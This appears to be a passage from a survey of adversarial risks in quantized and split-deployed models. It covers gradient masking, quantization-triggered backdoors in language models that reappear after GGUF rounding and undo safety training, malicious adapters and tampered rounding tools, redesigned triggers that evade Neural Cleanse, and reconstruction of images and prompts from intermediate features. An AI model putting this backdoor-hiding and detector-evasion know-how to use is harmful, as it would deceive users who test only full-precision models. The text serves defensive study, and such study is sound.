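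Masking can make a vulnerable network appear robust. Square Attack tries random coloured squares on an image and keeps those that increase the error. When it attacked the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network directly, the network kept 82.3% accuracy, but images the attack had made on the full-precision version cut that accuracy to 29.9%. The direct attack had therefore missed weaknesses in the 8-bit network.

Costa and Pinto nevertheless conclude that quantization moves images further from the class boundaries, because several attacks made larger changes to fool 8-bit networks. On the coffee network, one attack's total change was 3.6 times as large. But the change an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work, and when masking hampers the search, the attack will make a larger change than necessary.

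Two studies from 2026 support the more sceptical reading. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) avoided the staircase by training a smooth imitation of an 8-bit network. They sent the network 50,000 pictures, recorded only the class it assigned to each, and trained a larger network on those answers. The imitation agreed with the original 82% to 84% of the time. FGSM and PGD images made on imitations of this kind cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 microcontroller network by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best competing attack, which also used the confidence scores, cut it by 19.7 points. Against full-precision networks, the new method did worse than existing attacks.

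The attacker in this scenario feeds images straight into the device's hardware and watches an output pin. At the camera's maximum of 30 frames a second, 50,000 queries take about 28 minutes. But Huckelberry and colleagues took their images from the target's own training data, which a real attacker might not have.

In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested networks that interpret brain signals. They simulated 8-bit rounding in software that still supplied usable gradients, and the simulation agreed with a real 8-bit version on 95% to 98% of predictions. Under the same PGD attack, one network's accuracy was 22% to 24% whether they left it at full precision, pruned half its weights or quantized it in either of two ways. Compression gave no protection once the attacker had usable gradients, which fits the masking explanation well, although the inputs were signals rather than images.

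An attacker can also pursue the opposite of DIVA's goal by targeting weaknesses that remain after rounding. Yang and colleagues built a substitute model that alternates between quantized and full-precision activations (the numbers its layers pass on). Attacks made with this model had success rates 4.6 to 20.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier attacks against full-precision networks, and 2.6 to 11.8 points higher against quantized ones.

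### Defences that fit on small hardware

A microcontroller has a few megabytes of memory at most, so a defence that runs alongside the network is often too large. Costa and Pinto tested six defences designed for full-precision networks. For defences that change how the network is trained, they trained the full-precision network and then quantized it.

| Defence | How it works | Effect after quantization | Fits on a microcontroller |
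| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | Attacks need larger changes | Yes |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | Does the same with a different loss | Attacks need larger changes | Yes |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Trains on images that fool other networks | Inconsistent | Yes |
| Defensive distillation | Trains on another network's softened answers | Inconsistent | Yes |
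| Feature Squeezing | Reduces the colours and smooths the picture | Removes small changes, struggles with large ones | With suitable arithmetic hardware |
| Pixel Defend | Repaints the picture with a second network | Usually weaker than Feature Squeezing | No |

Whenever a training method protected the full-precision network against an attack, it also protected the quantized one. Such methods suit small devices because all the extra computation happens before the model ships, but they reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. PGD training lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network from 87.5% to about 82% and the person detector from 91% to 78%, while the coffee network lost only one point.

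None of the four training methods reliably stopped adversarial examples made on the full-precision model from transferring to the 8-bit one. Adversarial training can even undo some of the accidental benefit of rounding, because it forces DeepFool to make larger changes, which are more likely to survive the rounding.

The filters may be less effective than they look, because Costa and Pinto tested them only on images made against undefended networks. An attacker who accounts for the filter when computing changes to an image might find ones it doesn't remove. Pixel Defend is also impractical here because its repainting network has more than 2 million parameters.

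A more direct approach is to train the compressed model to resist attacks, as Cao and colleagues did with pruned networks. For quantization, the usual method adds attacks to quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding while the network learns. According to *Recti-Q* (2026), a paper on robot vision, such methods typically need the full training data and expensive retraining. A company that only converts a finished model may have neither the data nor the budget. *Recti-Q* proposes repairing a quantized network without changing its weights, but it targets changes in ordinary conditions, not deliberate attacks.

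The choice of compression method may also matter. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) found that, under heavy attacks, distilled networks were 20 to 60 percentage points more accurate than pruned networks of the same size. This is a reason to prefer distillation, although both kinds remained vulnerable. The paper attributes its quantized networks' better scores to gradient masking.

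### Detecting attacks before upload

Some devices only collect pictures and leave the classification to the cloud. *RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) puts a small detector on such a device to block adversarial examples before the device sends them. The detector has three layers and takes up about 12 kilobytes.

For each picture, the detector averages the size of a layer's outputs, which the paper calls "energy" (unrelated to electricity). Training pushes this number towards 0.1 for ordinary pictures and, in the first layer, towards 0.9 for attacked ones. The device sends pictures with clearly low values to the cloud and blocks those with clearly high values. Only doubtful pictures continue to the next layer. This early exit cuts the electricity used for detection by 66%.

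The 16-bit version blocked PGD attacks almost perfectly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, PGD with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels fooled the unprotected cloud classifier on 96% of images, and the detector blocked all of these. AutoAttack succeeded on 13% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 69% without the detector, and on 18% of images in TinyImageNet, a harder set. The detector also blocked some unaltered images, reducing the system's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 62% to 59%. It detected images with random noise about as well as PGD images, so it may be reacting to noise in general and might reject grainy photographs taken at night.

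In simulations of a custom chip, the detector used 25 to 64 times less energy than two earlier designs that run part of the cloud's classifier. Sending a CIFAR picture over Wi-Fi takes 6.8 millijoules, so blocking 10,000 attacks saves 68 joules. Moitra and colleagues also claim that the whole system is more than 166 times as efficient as one that detects attacks in the cloud. That figure must describe something narrower than total energy, because half the pictures in their test were clean and still had to be sent. Blocking all the attacks could at best halve the energy spent on sending.

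The detector is less energy-efficient on a Raspberry Pi. Based on the measured current and time, running all three layers takes about 1.9 millijoules and sending a picture takes about 6.7. With early exit, detection averages roughly 0.6 millijoules. The device uses this energy on every picture but saves 6.7 millijoules only when it blocks one, so detection saves energy overall only if at least about one picture in ten is an attack. Few doorbells face that many attacks, so on most devices, security would have to justify the extra energy use.

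In the "white-box" tests that Moitra and colleagues report, the attacker knew only the classifier used to make the detector's training examples, and no reported attack used the detector's own gradients. An attacker could extract the 12-kilobyte detector from a device and use it much as DIVA uses a second model, looking for a change to the image that fools the cloud's classifier while keeping the detector's "energy" low. Until somebody tests this, the detection rates apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

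## Backdoors that appear only after a model is compressed

Hao and colleagues had to alter each photograph to exploit differences that compression causes by accident. Whoever trains a model can also create such differences on purpose, producing a quantization-triggered backdoor. The full-precision model passes its tests, but the quantized version misbehaves, often on ordinary inputs.

### Who publishes, quantizes and runs the model

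Suppose a company publishes a language model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A volunteer quantizes it and uploads several smaller versions, and a user downloads the 4-bit version and runs it on a laptop or phone. In the main form of the attack, the company is malicious, while the volunteer and the user are honest. The company can't control how the volunteer quantizes the model, but it knows which methods are popular.

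*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain for GGUF, a file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, which run language models on personal hardware. The paper reports more than 70,000 shared models that use GGUF's main quantization methods, and over 100 million downloads. These methods need more computation than simpler ones, so a third party usually quantizes the model. The attack works if people test the full-precision model and then run the quantized one without testing it.

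### How a harmless model can round to a harmful one

On a grid with a step of 0.1, every weight from 0.15 to 0.25 rounds to 0.2. A weight can therefore move from 0.16 to 0.24 without changing its quantized value.

A content filter might multiply two inputs by two weights, add the results, and block the content if the sum is positive. If its weights are 0.24 and −0.16, they round to 0.2 and −0.2.

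| Input | Full-precision score | Quantized score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.16, blocked | 0.10, blocked |
| (1, 1.2) | 0.048, blocked | −0.04, allowed |

To build such a model, an attacker first trains one that misbehaves and works out which values its weights round to. The attacker then trains it at full precision until it behaves well, while keeping each weight inside the interval that rounds to the same value as before. Rounding the weights undoes this second stage of training and restores the harmful model. The method works like PGD, but changes weights instead of pixels.

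Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, define the set of all models that a quantizer Q turns into the same quantized model as M:

E(M) = { M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M) }

They prove that two models in this set can behave differently. They take a weight that affects an output and can change within its interval. Changing it alters the full-precision model's output but leaves the quantized model the same. Testing the full-precision model therefore can't guarantee how the quantized one behaves. The proof shows only that a difference is possible, and that difference might be tiny, so the evidence for serious harm comes from experiments.

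Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021). In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to language models and to simple quantizers whose intervals an attacker can calculate exactly. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), Yang, Tsai and Yu report that a version of Gemma-2B, a small language model, altered by the 2024 attack used a planted keyword in 0.07% of its answers at full precision and in 80% to 93% after quantization.

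### The attack on GGUF

GGUF's main methods, called k-quants, store each weight in roughly 2 to 6 bits. They divide the weights into small blocks of 16 or 32 and search for the grid that fits each block best. If xᵢ is a weight, Qᵢ the whole number that the file stores for it, and cᵢ its importance, the search looks for the scale s and offset m that minimize

Σᵢ cᵢ · (xᵢ − (Qᵢ · s + m))²

(Some versions leave out the offset.) K-quants then round the scales and offsets too.

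Because the scale depends on all the weights in the block, changing one weight can change how the others round. With a scale of 0.10, a weight of 0.16 is 1.6 steps and rounds to 2. If changes to other weights raise the scale to 0.11, the same weight is 1.45 steps and rounds to 1. The 2024 attack kept the rounding grid constant by freezing the largest weights. Freezing them doesn't keep a k-quant's grid constant, so the attacker could no longer calculate exact intervals.

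Egashira and colleagues got around this by limiting each weight to a narrower interval, between its original value and the value that the quantized file would restore. For example, a weight of 0.23 that is restored as 0.20 may take any value from 0.20 to 0.23. The rounding error can then only shrink, and the stored number usually stays the same. They also froze the weights that mainly determine the shared scales.

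These error-based intervals give the attacker less room to change the weights than exact intervals would. If weights fall evenly between grid points, their average distance to the nearest point is a quarter of a step, so the average error-based interval should be a quarter as wide as the exact one. On two simpler quantizers where both kinds of interval can be calculated, the error-based ones were three to four times narrower, but still wide enough to hide the harmful behaviour.

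A publisher who doesn't know which version people will download needs one model that works for all of them. But one format may allow a weight only to rise, while another allows it only to fall. Egashira and colleagues therefore widened the smaller intervals until most of them overlapped, though this risked changing the rounding.

The experiments covered nine k-quant data types on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table gives the Llama results for attacks on all nine types at once. GitHub's CodeQL scanner checked the code the models wrote for security flaws, and another language model judged the refusals.

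| Planted behaviour | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code with no detected flaws | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3–44.4% | 88.7 points |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% | 85.0 points |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% | 30.1 points |

The last column gives the paper's headline figures, each taken from the one of the nine types on which that attack worked best. The smallest gaps are 55.6, 23.0 and 19.5 points. The figure for code is also high partly because the attacked model wrote safer code at full precision than the original did. The worst quantized version scored 60.2 points below the original, which is still a severe loss, and the high full-precision score would attract careful users. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the attacked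 code model scored 65.6% at full precision and about 65% at 4 bits, against 65.9% for the original.

The attack could also undo safety training. On a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, prompts designed to get harmful answers worked 20.0% of the time before the attack and 4.3% after it, while the model was still at full precision. Once the attacked model was quantized to 4 bits, they worked 92.0% of the time. On three other small models, they worked 75% to 94% of the time after the attack and quantization.

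GGUF's complicated search therefore didn't protect it. Attacks on two other optimized quantizers, HQQ and GPTQ, had mixed results. On the smallest Qwen model, the share of secure code fell from 88.4% to 13.0% with HQQ and from 96.0% to 42.6% with GPTQ, but the planted keyword appeared in at most 1.3% of answers.

### Backdoors inserted by the quantization tool

A malicious quantization tool can add a backdoor to a model even if its publisher is honest. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a counterfeit software package, a dishonest compression service, or a rogue employee who replaces the rounding code. They cite an attack on Python packages that affected more than 170,000 users as evidence that such tampering can spread.

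The QuRA attack changes only whether each weight rounds up or down. A normal tool would usually round 0.23 to 0.2, but QuRA may round it to 0.3. It chooses the directions so that a small pattern in the corner of a picture pushes the network, layer by layer, towards a class the attacker chose. It rounds the other weights to preserve accuracy on ordinary pictures. For data, it needs only the few hundred unlabelled examples that users commonly supply to compression tools for calibration.

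At 4 bits, the pattern sent 87.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures to the attacker's class on a ResNet-18 and over 99% on two other networks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was at most 0.6 points below that of normal quantization. An 8-bit grid is about 16 times finer, so rounding can change each weight less, and success on the ResNet-18 fell to 35.1%. On TinyImageNet the 8-bit attack reached 95%, but accuracy dropped from 53% to 20%, which users would notice. A small vision transformer remained vulnerable at 8 bits, with success rates of at least 98% and almost no loss of accuracy.

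Chen and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, a scanner that looks for an unusually small pattern that can make a model assign pictures to one class. It flagged seven of nine attacked models. When the researchers redesigned the trigger patterns to avoid detection, it flagged none. Scanners of this type also need gradients, which current tools don't directly provide for quantized models.

They suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals instead. Rounding to the nearest value never moves a weight by more than half a step. If the step is 0.1, moving 0.23 to 0.3 is 0.7 of a step. A move that large would suggest tampering but not prove it, because some legitimate quantizers also round away from the nearest value to improve accuracy. A user could also quantize the model again with a separately obtained copy of the tool and compare the two files, which should be identical if the method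 is deterministic.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong quantizer

A malicious publisher has to guess which quantizer someone else will use on the model. Dardini and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess on two English-to-Ukrainian translation models. They planted a backdoor that swaps friend and enemy in military messages, so that "hostile personnel at checkpoint" becomes "friendly personnel at checkpoint".

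Neither of the two models, NLLB and M2M100, swapped the terms at full precision. When the attack targeted the quantizer that was actually used, NLLB swapped 56% of them at 8 bits and 82% with the 4-bit format NF4, while M2M100 swapped 83% and 85%. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell by 2 to 6 points, so a user who compared the two versions might have noticed a difference. The messages came from templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be from real messages.

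They then aimed the attack at 8-bit quantization and deployed the models with other quantizers. M2M100's rate fell from 86% at 8 bits to about 6% with all three 4-bit formats tested. NLLB's fell from 84% to 5% with two of those formats but only to 46% with the third, NF4, so the number of bits doesn't determine whether the backdoor survives. NLLB's 8-bit rate was 56% in the first experiment, so small differences between runs mean little.

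An unexpected quantizer is therefore a partial defence, but an attacker can prepare for it. Dardini and colleagues raised NLLB's rate with NF4 from 46% to 72% by changing which weights they adjusted while hiding the backdoor, though the same change barely raised the rate on M2M100.

### Adapters that misbehave on a quantized model

Developers often customize a large model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights, and leave the base model unchanged. The usual kind, LoRA, stores its changes to each layer as the product of two narrow matrices:

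ΔW = B · A

For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-16 adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer might take a trusted base model, add a stranger's adapter for content moderation, test the two together at full precision, and then quantize the base model to fit on a small machine.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious adapter can exploit the rounding errors that untampered quantization introduces into a trusted base model. Suppose the base model contributes 0.24 to a filter's score and the adapter contributes −0.22. The total is 0.02, and the filter blocks the request. If quantization lowers the base model's contribution to 0.20, the total becomes −0.02 and the filter lets the request through. The base model is public, so an attacker can run common quantizers on it and study these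 errors in advance.

They trained each adapter against five 4-bit methods and varied the rounding errors so that it would also work with settings not used in training. The adapters misclassify a whole category of input without needing a special trigger. The moderation adapter, for instance, labels requests about a restricted subject as safe. The table shows how often each adapter produced the output the attacker had chosen for its target inputs.

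| Adapter's task | Full precision | The five methods used in training | Other 4-bit toolkits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content moderation | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 43.7% |
| Financial sentiment | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 40.3–77.8% |
| Choosing a software function | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 43.8–55.2% |

A benign moderation adapter made the same error 7.3% of the time at full precision, so the malicious adapter did not stand out. The overall size of the malicious adapter's weights was also almost unchanged. With an 8-bit quantization method, the attack succeeded only 12% to 16% of the time. Merging the adapter into the base model before quantizing reduced the average success rate to between 43% and 63%, which is still too high for merging to count as a defence.

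### Testing the exact file that will run

The most direct defence is to test the quantized model in the configuration that the device will use. Jiayang Li and colleagues propose a paired audit, which runs the same labelled inputs through the full-precision and quantized versions. For each group of inputs it calculates

H = (answers right before quantization and wrong after) / (inputs in the group)

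and rejects the model if H exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group. Counting new errors is better than comparing overall accuracy, which understated the effect of quantization in Hao and colleagues' tests.

With 60 inputs per group, the audit detected 99% to 100% of the malicious adapters in every combination of the three tasks and five methods. It wrongly rejected benign adapters 4% of the time in one combination, 1% in another, and never in the other 13.

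These adapters were fairly easy to catch because each attacked a large category. For the financial task, the tolerance was 50%, so the audit flagged an adapter only if at least 31 of the 60 answers in a group went wrong. An attacker who targeted one company's news might change only two or three. A lower tolerance and more specific test inputs would help, but they would cause more false alarms and take more work. The audit would probably also miss QuRA, since ordinary test pictures don't contain its trigger.

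Testers need a way to score free-text answers, as CodeQL scores code. They also have to repeat the tests for each quantized version. That is a lot of work for a volunteer who uploads nine versions of every model, but a company that ships one version in its app has less reason to skip the tests.

### Removing a backdoor

A simple repair is to add random noise to the full-precision weights before quantizing them. On the grid with a step of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a weight of 0.24 a 31% chance of crossing the boundary at 0.25 and rounding to 0.3, while a weight of 0.20 almost never crosses a boundary. The noise therefore mostly changes the rounding of weights near a boundary, which can break the pattern the attacker relied on.

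Egashira and colleagues found that noise restored code security in their GGUF tests, but the right amount depended on the model. A standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1, while the 3-billion-weight Qwen model needed 0.001, a level that began to damage Llama. They had to find these values by trial.

QVec, the method of Kaihsun Yang and colleagues, replaces random noise with a deliberate push. It borrows from task arithmetic, a technique that edits a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting differences between sets of weights. QVec calculates the change that quantization makes, subtracts a fraction α of it from the original weights W, and quantizes the result:

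δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − α · δ

For a weight of 0.24, δ is −0.04, so with α = 0.5 the corrected weight is 0.26, which rounds to 0.3. A weight of 0.22 becomes 0.23 and still rounds to 0.2. QVec changes the rounded values of the weights that rounding would have moved furthest. In an attacked model, these probably include many that the attacker shifted to hide the backdoor, and pushing them further in the direction of that shift preserves the good behaviour after rounding.

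The table compares noise and QVec on attacks from 2021 and 2024. Lower figures are better in every row except the one for secure code, where higher figures are better.

| Model and measure | Quantization | No defence | Noise | QVec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, planted keyword | 8-bit | 92.9% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| Gemma-2B, refusals | FP4 | 60.7% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| StarCoder-1B, secure code | 8-bit | 2.7% | 48.4% | 77% |
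| ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, 2021 attack | 4-bit | 99.0% | 99.2% | 1.3–1.9% |
| MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, 2024 attack | 4-bit | 97.3% | 32.8% | 9.3–18.2% |

QVec is more reliable than noise overall, but the paper's claim of consistent suppression is too strong. Two defences from 2024, EFRAP and LAC, adjust the quantization process and reduced the attack's success rate to about 5% in the last case. QVec can also make a model less capable. Removing the keyword from the NF4 version of Gemma-2B cut its MMLU score from 38.9% to 31.9%. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the model lost about half its advantage over guessing.

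Choosing α is also difficult. The published algorithm selects the value with the lowest attack success among those that keep accuracy acceptable. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success and would have to rely on accuracy alone, so the results in practice may be worse.

The best defense Jiayang Li and colleagues found against malicious adapters was to train the adapter further on the quantized base, using up to 256 trusted examples. Average attack success fell from 75–99% to 0–6%, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the adapter's weights also worked well for moderation and function choice, but on financial sentiment it left attack success at 30% and cut the accuracy score by 22 points. Removing the smallest 30% of the weights gave almost no protection.

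A mathematical guarantee would be better than any of these repairs. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that a change Δθ in the weights can alter a classifier's answer to an input only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖₂

Here γ is the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, L limits how fast the scores can change with the weights, and ‖Δθ‖₂ is the total size of the change in the weights. If γ is 2 and L is 10, any change smaller than about 0.14 leaves that input correctly classified. But rounding 8 billion weights by 0.001 each gives a total change of about 89, so the guarantee is unlikely to help with a large language model. The paper also shows that low-rank compression, which approximates a layer with smaller matrices, can activate backdoors just as quantization can.

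### Who can apply each defence

| Defence | Who can apply it | Has it faced an attacker who adapted to it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired audit | Anyone with both versions and labelled inputs | No |
| Noise or QVec | Whoever quantizes the model | No |
| Further training of an adapter | A developer with trusted examples | No |
| Unexpected quantizer | Whoever quantizes the model | Yes, and adapters trained on several methods often still worked |
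| Neural Cleanse | Anyone who can compute the quantized model's gradients | Yes, and redesigned triggers evaded it |

The "no" entries matter because a publisher can read about a defence before releasing a model. The publisher could, for instance, train a backdoor to survive typical amounts of noise, or simulate QVec's correction while hiding the backdoor. Such an attack might fail, since every extra requirement leaves less room inside the rounding intervals, but the experiments so far don't show whether it would.

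Someone who downloads only the quantized file can't use noise or QVec, because both start from the full-precision weights. They can test the model's answers, or download the original model and quantize it themselves with a tool they trust. Quantizing it themselves protects them from a dishonest uploader or a tampered tool, but it will activate a backdoor that the original model's publisher planted.

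## Reconstructing private inputs from a network split between device and server

In split inference, a device such as a doorbell camera sends intermediate features to a server instead of the pictures themselves. Whoever receives these features can often reconstruct something close to the original picture. This harms the user's privacy but leaves the network's answers correct.

The device and the server together compute

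y = g(f(x))

where x is the user's picture or text, f stands for the layers on the device, g for the layers on the server, and y for the answer. The device sends the features z = f(x). Feature inversion means reconstructing x from z.

The attacker is usually whoever runs the server, whether an edge server or the cloud. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, point out that encrypting the connection doesn't help against this attacker, because the server ordinarily has to decrypt z before it can run g. Wang, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy*, also consider an outsider who intercepts the features. They assume that the cloud knows the weights of f, while the outsider can only use the service like any other customer. (Someone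 on the link could also change z instead of reading it, which is a different attack.)

### Searching for the input or training a decoder

He, Zhang and Lee published the first systematic study of these attacks in 2019. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), an attacker who knows f searches for an input that produces the observed features. An attacker who can only run f on chosen pictures trains a decoder, and one who neither knows f nor can run it first builds an imitation of f.

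The search solves

x* = argmin over x′ of d(f(x′), z) + λR(x′)

where d measures how far the candidate's features are from z, R penalizes pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets the balance. The attacker starts from noise and follows the gradient, as in PGD, but stops when the features match instead of when the answer is wrong.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and f computes their sum and difference, then replaces negative results with zero, as many networks do. The picture (0.7, 0.4) gives z = (1.1, 0.3), which no other picture produces. The picture (0.4, 0.7) gives z = (1.1, 0), because its difference of −0.3 becomes zero, but (0.3, 0.8) and (0.55, 0.55) give the same z. An attacker who uses a penalty to favor smooth pictures would choose (0.55, 0.55) instead of the
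true picture, (0.4, 0.7). Where f has discarded information, the reconstruction depends on what the attacker assumes about pictures.

A decoder h learns those assumptions from examples. The attacker runs f on many pictures xᵢ and trains h to minimize

average of ‖h(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

Training takes a while, but afterwards the decoder turns each new z into a picture in one pass. It needs no gradients from f. Anyone who buys the same doorbell can try to collect training pairs, because every unit normally runs the same first layers.

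The early search methods worked best on shallow networks and small images. But *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) reports reconstructing 224-by-224-pixel images from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 features, without using any real images to train the attack.

### Attacks that use an image generator

Recent attacks replace the simple smoothness penalty with a generator, a network already trained to produce realistic pictures. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image-making programs. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses StyleGAN2, which turns a list of numbers into a face.

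Progressive feature optimization begins by trying many random lists of numbers and refining them until the generated face produces features close to z. It then adjusts the numbers passing between blocks of the generator, StyleGAN2, working from the early blocks, which control the overall look of a face, to the later ones, which control details. A limit on the total adjustment at each block keeps the face from becoming distorted.

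The attack papers mostly score reconstructions with the structural similarity index, or SSIM. For pictures a and b, it is

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)]

Here μ is average brightness, σ² is variance, σₐ_b is the covariance between the pictures, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. The table gives the SSIM for 64-by-64-pixel faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a ResNet-18 split at three places.

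| Attack | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search with a smoothness penalty | 0.731 | 0.603 | 0.310 |
| Trained decoder | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| GLASS, an earlier search with a face generator | 0.885 | 0.801 | 0.636 |
| Progressive feature optimization | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |

Even the decoder, an older and simpler attack than either of those with generators, shows that the late split is less safe than it would seem from testing the plain search alone.

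Qiu and colleagues give their attacker the weights of the whole network, and they trained the generator on photographs of other people from the same collection. With a generator trained on a different collection of faces, the late-split score fell to 0.537. The attack also did much worse without the weights. These are substantial advantages, but the company running the server normally has the weights, and face photographs are easy to find.

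In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) removed the need for the split network's weights. Their attack, FIA-Flow, trains on at most 4,096 pictures paired with their features, about 0.3% of the ImageNet training set. One network translates the features into the compressed picture format used by the image generator Stable Diffusion. A second network corrects the translation in a single step, and a standard decoder turns the result into a picture.

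They measured whether an ordinary classifier still recognised the original subject in each reconstruction. They also asked a vision-language model to describe each original and its reconstruction and judge whether they showed the same main object. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, whose layers are grouped into four stages. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the reconstruction's pixels match the original's, and a rise of 10 decibels means the squared error has fallen to a tenth.

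| Split in | PSNR | Classifier recognises the subject | Same main object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | 30.0 dB | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Stage 2 | 29.7 dB | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Stage 3 | 26.3 dB | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Stage 4 | 20.3 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |

Moving the split from stage 1 to stage 3 barely changed what the attacker could recognise. Even with the split at the end of stage 4, which leaves the server almost none of the network to run, the classifier recognised more than a third of the subjects. Cutting the training set to 128 pairs reduced that share only to 27.7%.

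The stage 4 results also show why a single quality score can mislead. Without the correction step, the reconstructions had a slightly higher SSIM (0.603 instead of 0.584), but the classifier recognised just 4.4% of them. They were blurred but roughly right everywhere. The corrected ones were sharper, but some of their detail was presumably invented. A corrected picture of a dog might show the right breed but the wrong garden, which matters if somebody offers the picture as evidence of where the dog was.

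### Shuffled and missing image patches

A vision transformer first cuts a picture into square patches. ViT-B/16, a common version, makes 196 patches from a standard picture and carries a vector, called a token, for each patch through all its layers. At the start, it adds information about each patch's position to its token. After that, the layers can process the tokens in any order, so the device can shuffle them before sending them without changing the server's answer.

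Shuffling the tokens seems to protect privacy without any drawback. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) reports that it cut the average SSIM of an ordinary decoder's reconstructions from 0.700 to 0.246. An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the order, since 196 tokens can be arranged in about 10³⁶⁵ ways.

An attacker can infer the original order of shuffled tokens because each token still contains traces of its position. Leggio and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict these positions, and it remained accurate deep in the network. Their attack, SARA, puts each token back in its predicted place, uses a second network to fill any gaps, and passes the restored grid to a decoder. At several split points, it reconstructed shuffled images about as well as unshuffled ones.

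Dropping or merging tokens works better because it removes information. If the device discards 20 tokens after each of the first four layers, 116 of the 196 remain. Leggio and colleagues chose the amount of reduction that best balanced accuracy and privacy on their own index. At those settings, reduction noticeably degraded the reconstructions at the later splits of ViT-B/16. On MAE-B/16, which was first trained to fill in missing patches, SARA still achieved an SSIM above 0.5 at every depth. Training a network to reconstruct images apparently leaves features that help an attacker reconstruct them too.

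They also propose a defence that removes position information from the device's layers and retrains them one at a time to preserve the server's outputs, leaving the server's layers unchanged. Combined with shuffling, this kept the SSIM for ViT-B/16 between 0.36 and 0.39 at the splits tested, with 78% to 81% accuracy. They retrained SARA against the defended network, which makes the result more convincing than a test against an unprepared attacker. For MAE-B/16, the SSIM rose from 0.384 after the second layer to 0.501 after the eighth.

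A stronger version also trains the device's layers to defeat a position predictor. It cut the SSIM for ViT-B/16 to 0.21–0.29, but accuracy fell to 68–72%. The extra training suits MAE-B/16, the model that needs it most, because the SSIM stayed below 0.4 with little change in accuracy.

### Recovering the words of a prompt

Language models also carry one vector per token (a word or part of a word) through their layers. Liu and colleagues, who tested only images, suggest that this could make text hard to protect, since deep layers may keep information about each token.

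The search is easier for text because, in the usual kind of language model, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who has the first layers can therefore try every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keep the one whose vector matches, and move on to the next position. With 50,000 possible tokens and a prompt of 100 tokens, this takes at most 5 million trials, compared with about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, published in 2025, turned this idea into an algorithm that recovers the exact text. Noise or coarse rounding would make the matches less certain.

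Another paper from 2025, *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, considers a service in which several participants each run some of a model's layers. Its attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of airline reviews from Llama-65B, even with the largest number of layers between the text and the attacker. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, also from 2025, reports recovering a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. The recovered text scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missing and wrongly added tokens.

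Most sentences are still readable when about one token in eight is wrong. The wrong tokens could be names and numbers, which are harder to guess from context, but a medical question can be embarrassing even without those details.

### Whether a deeper split protects the input

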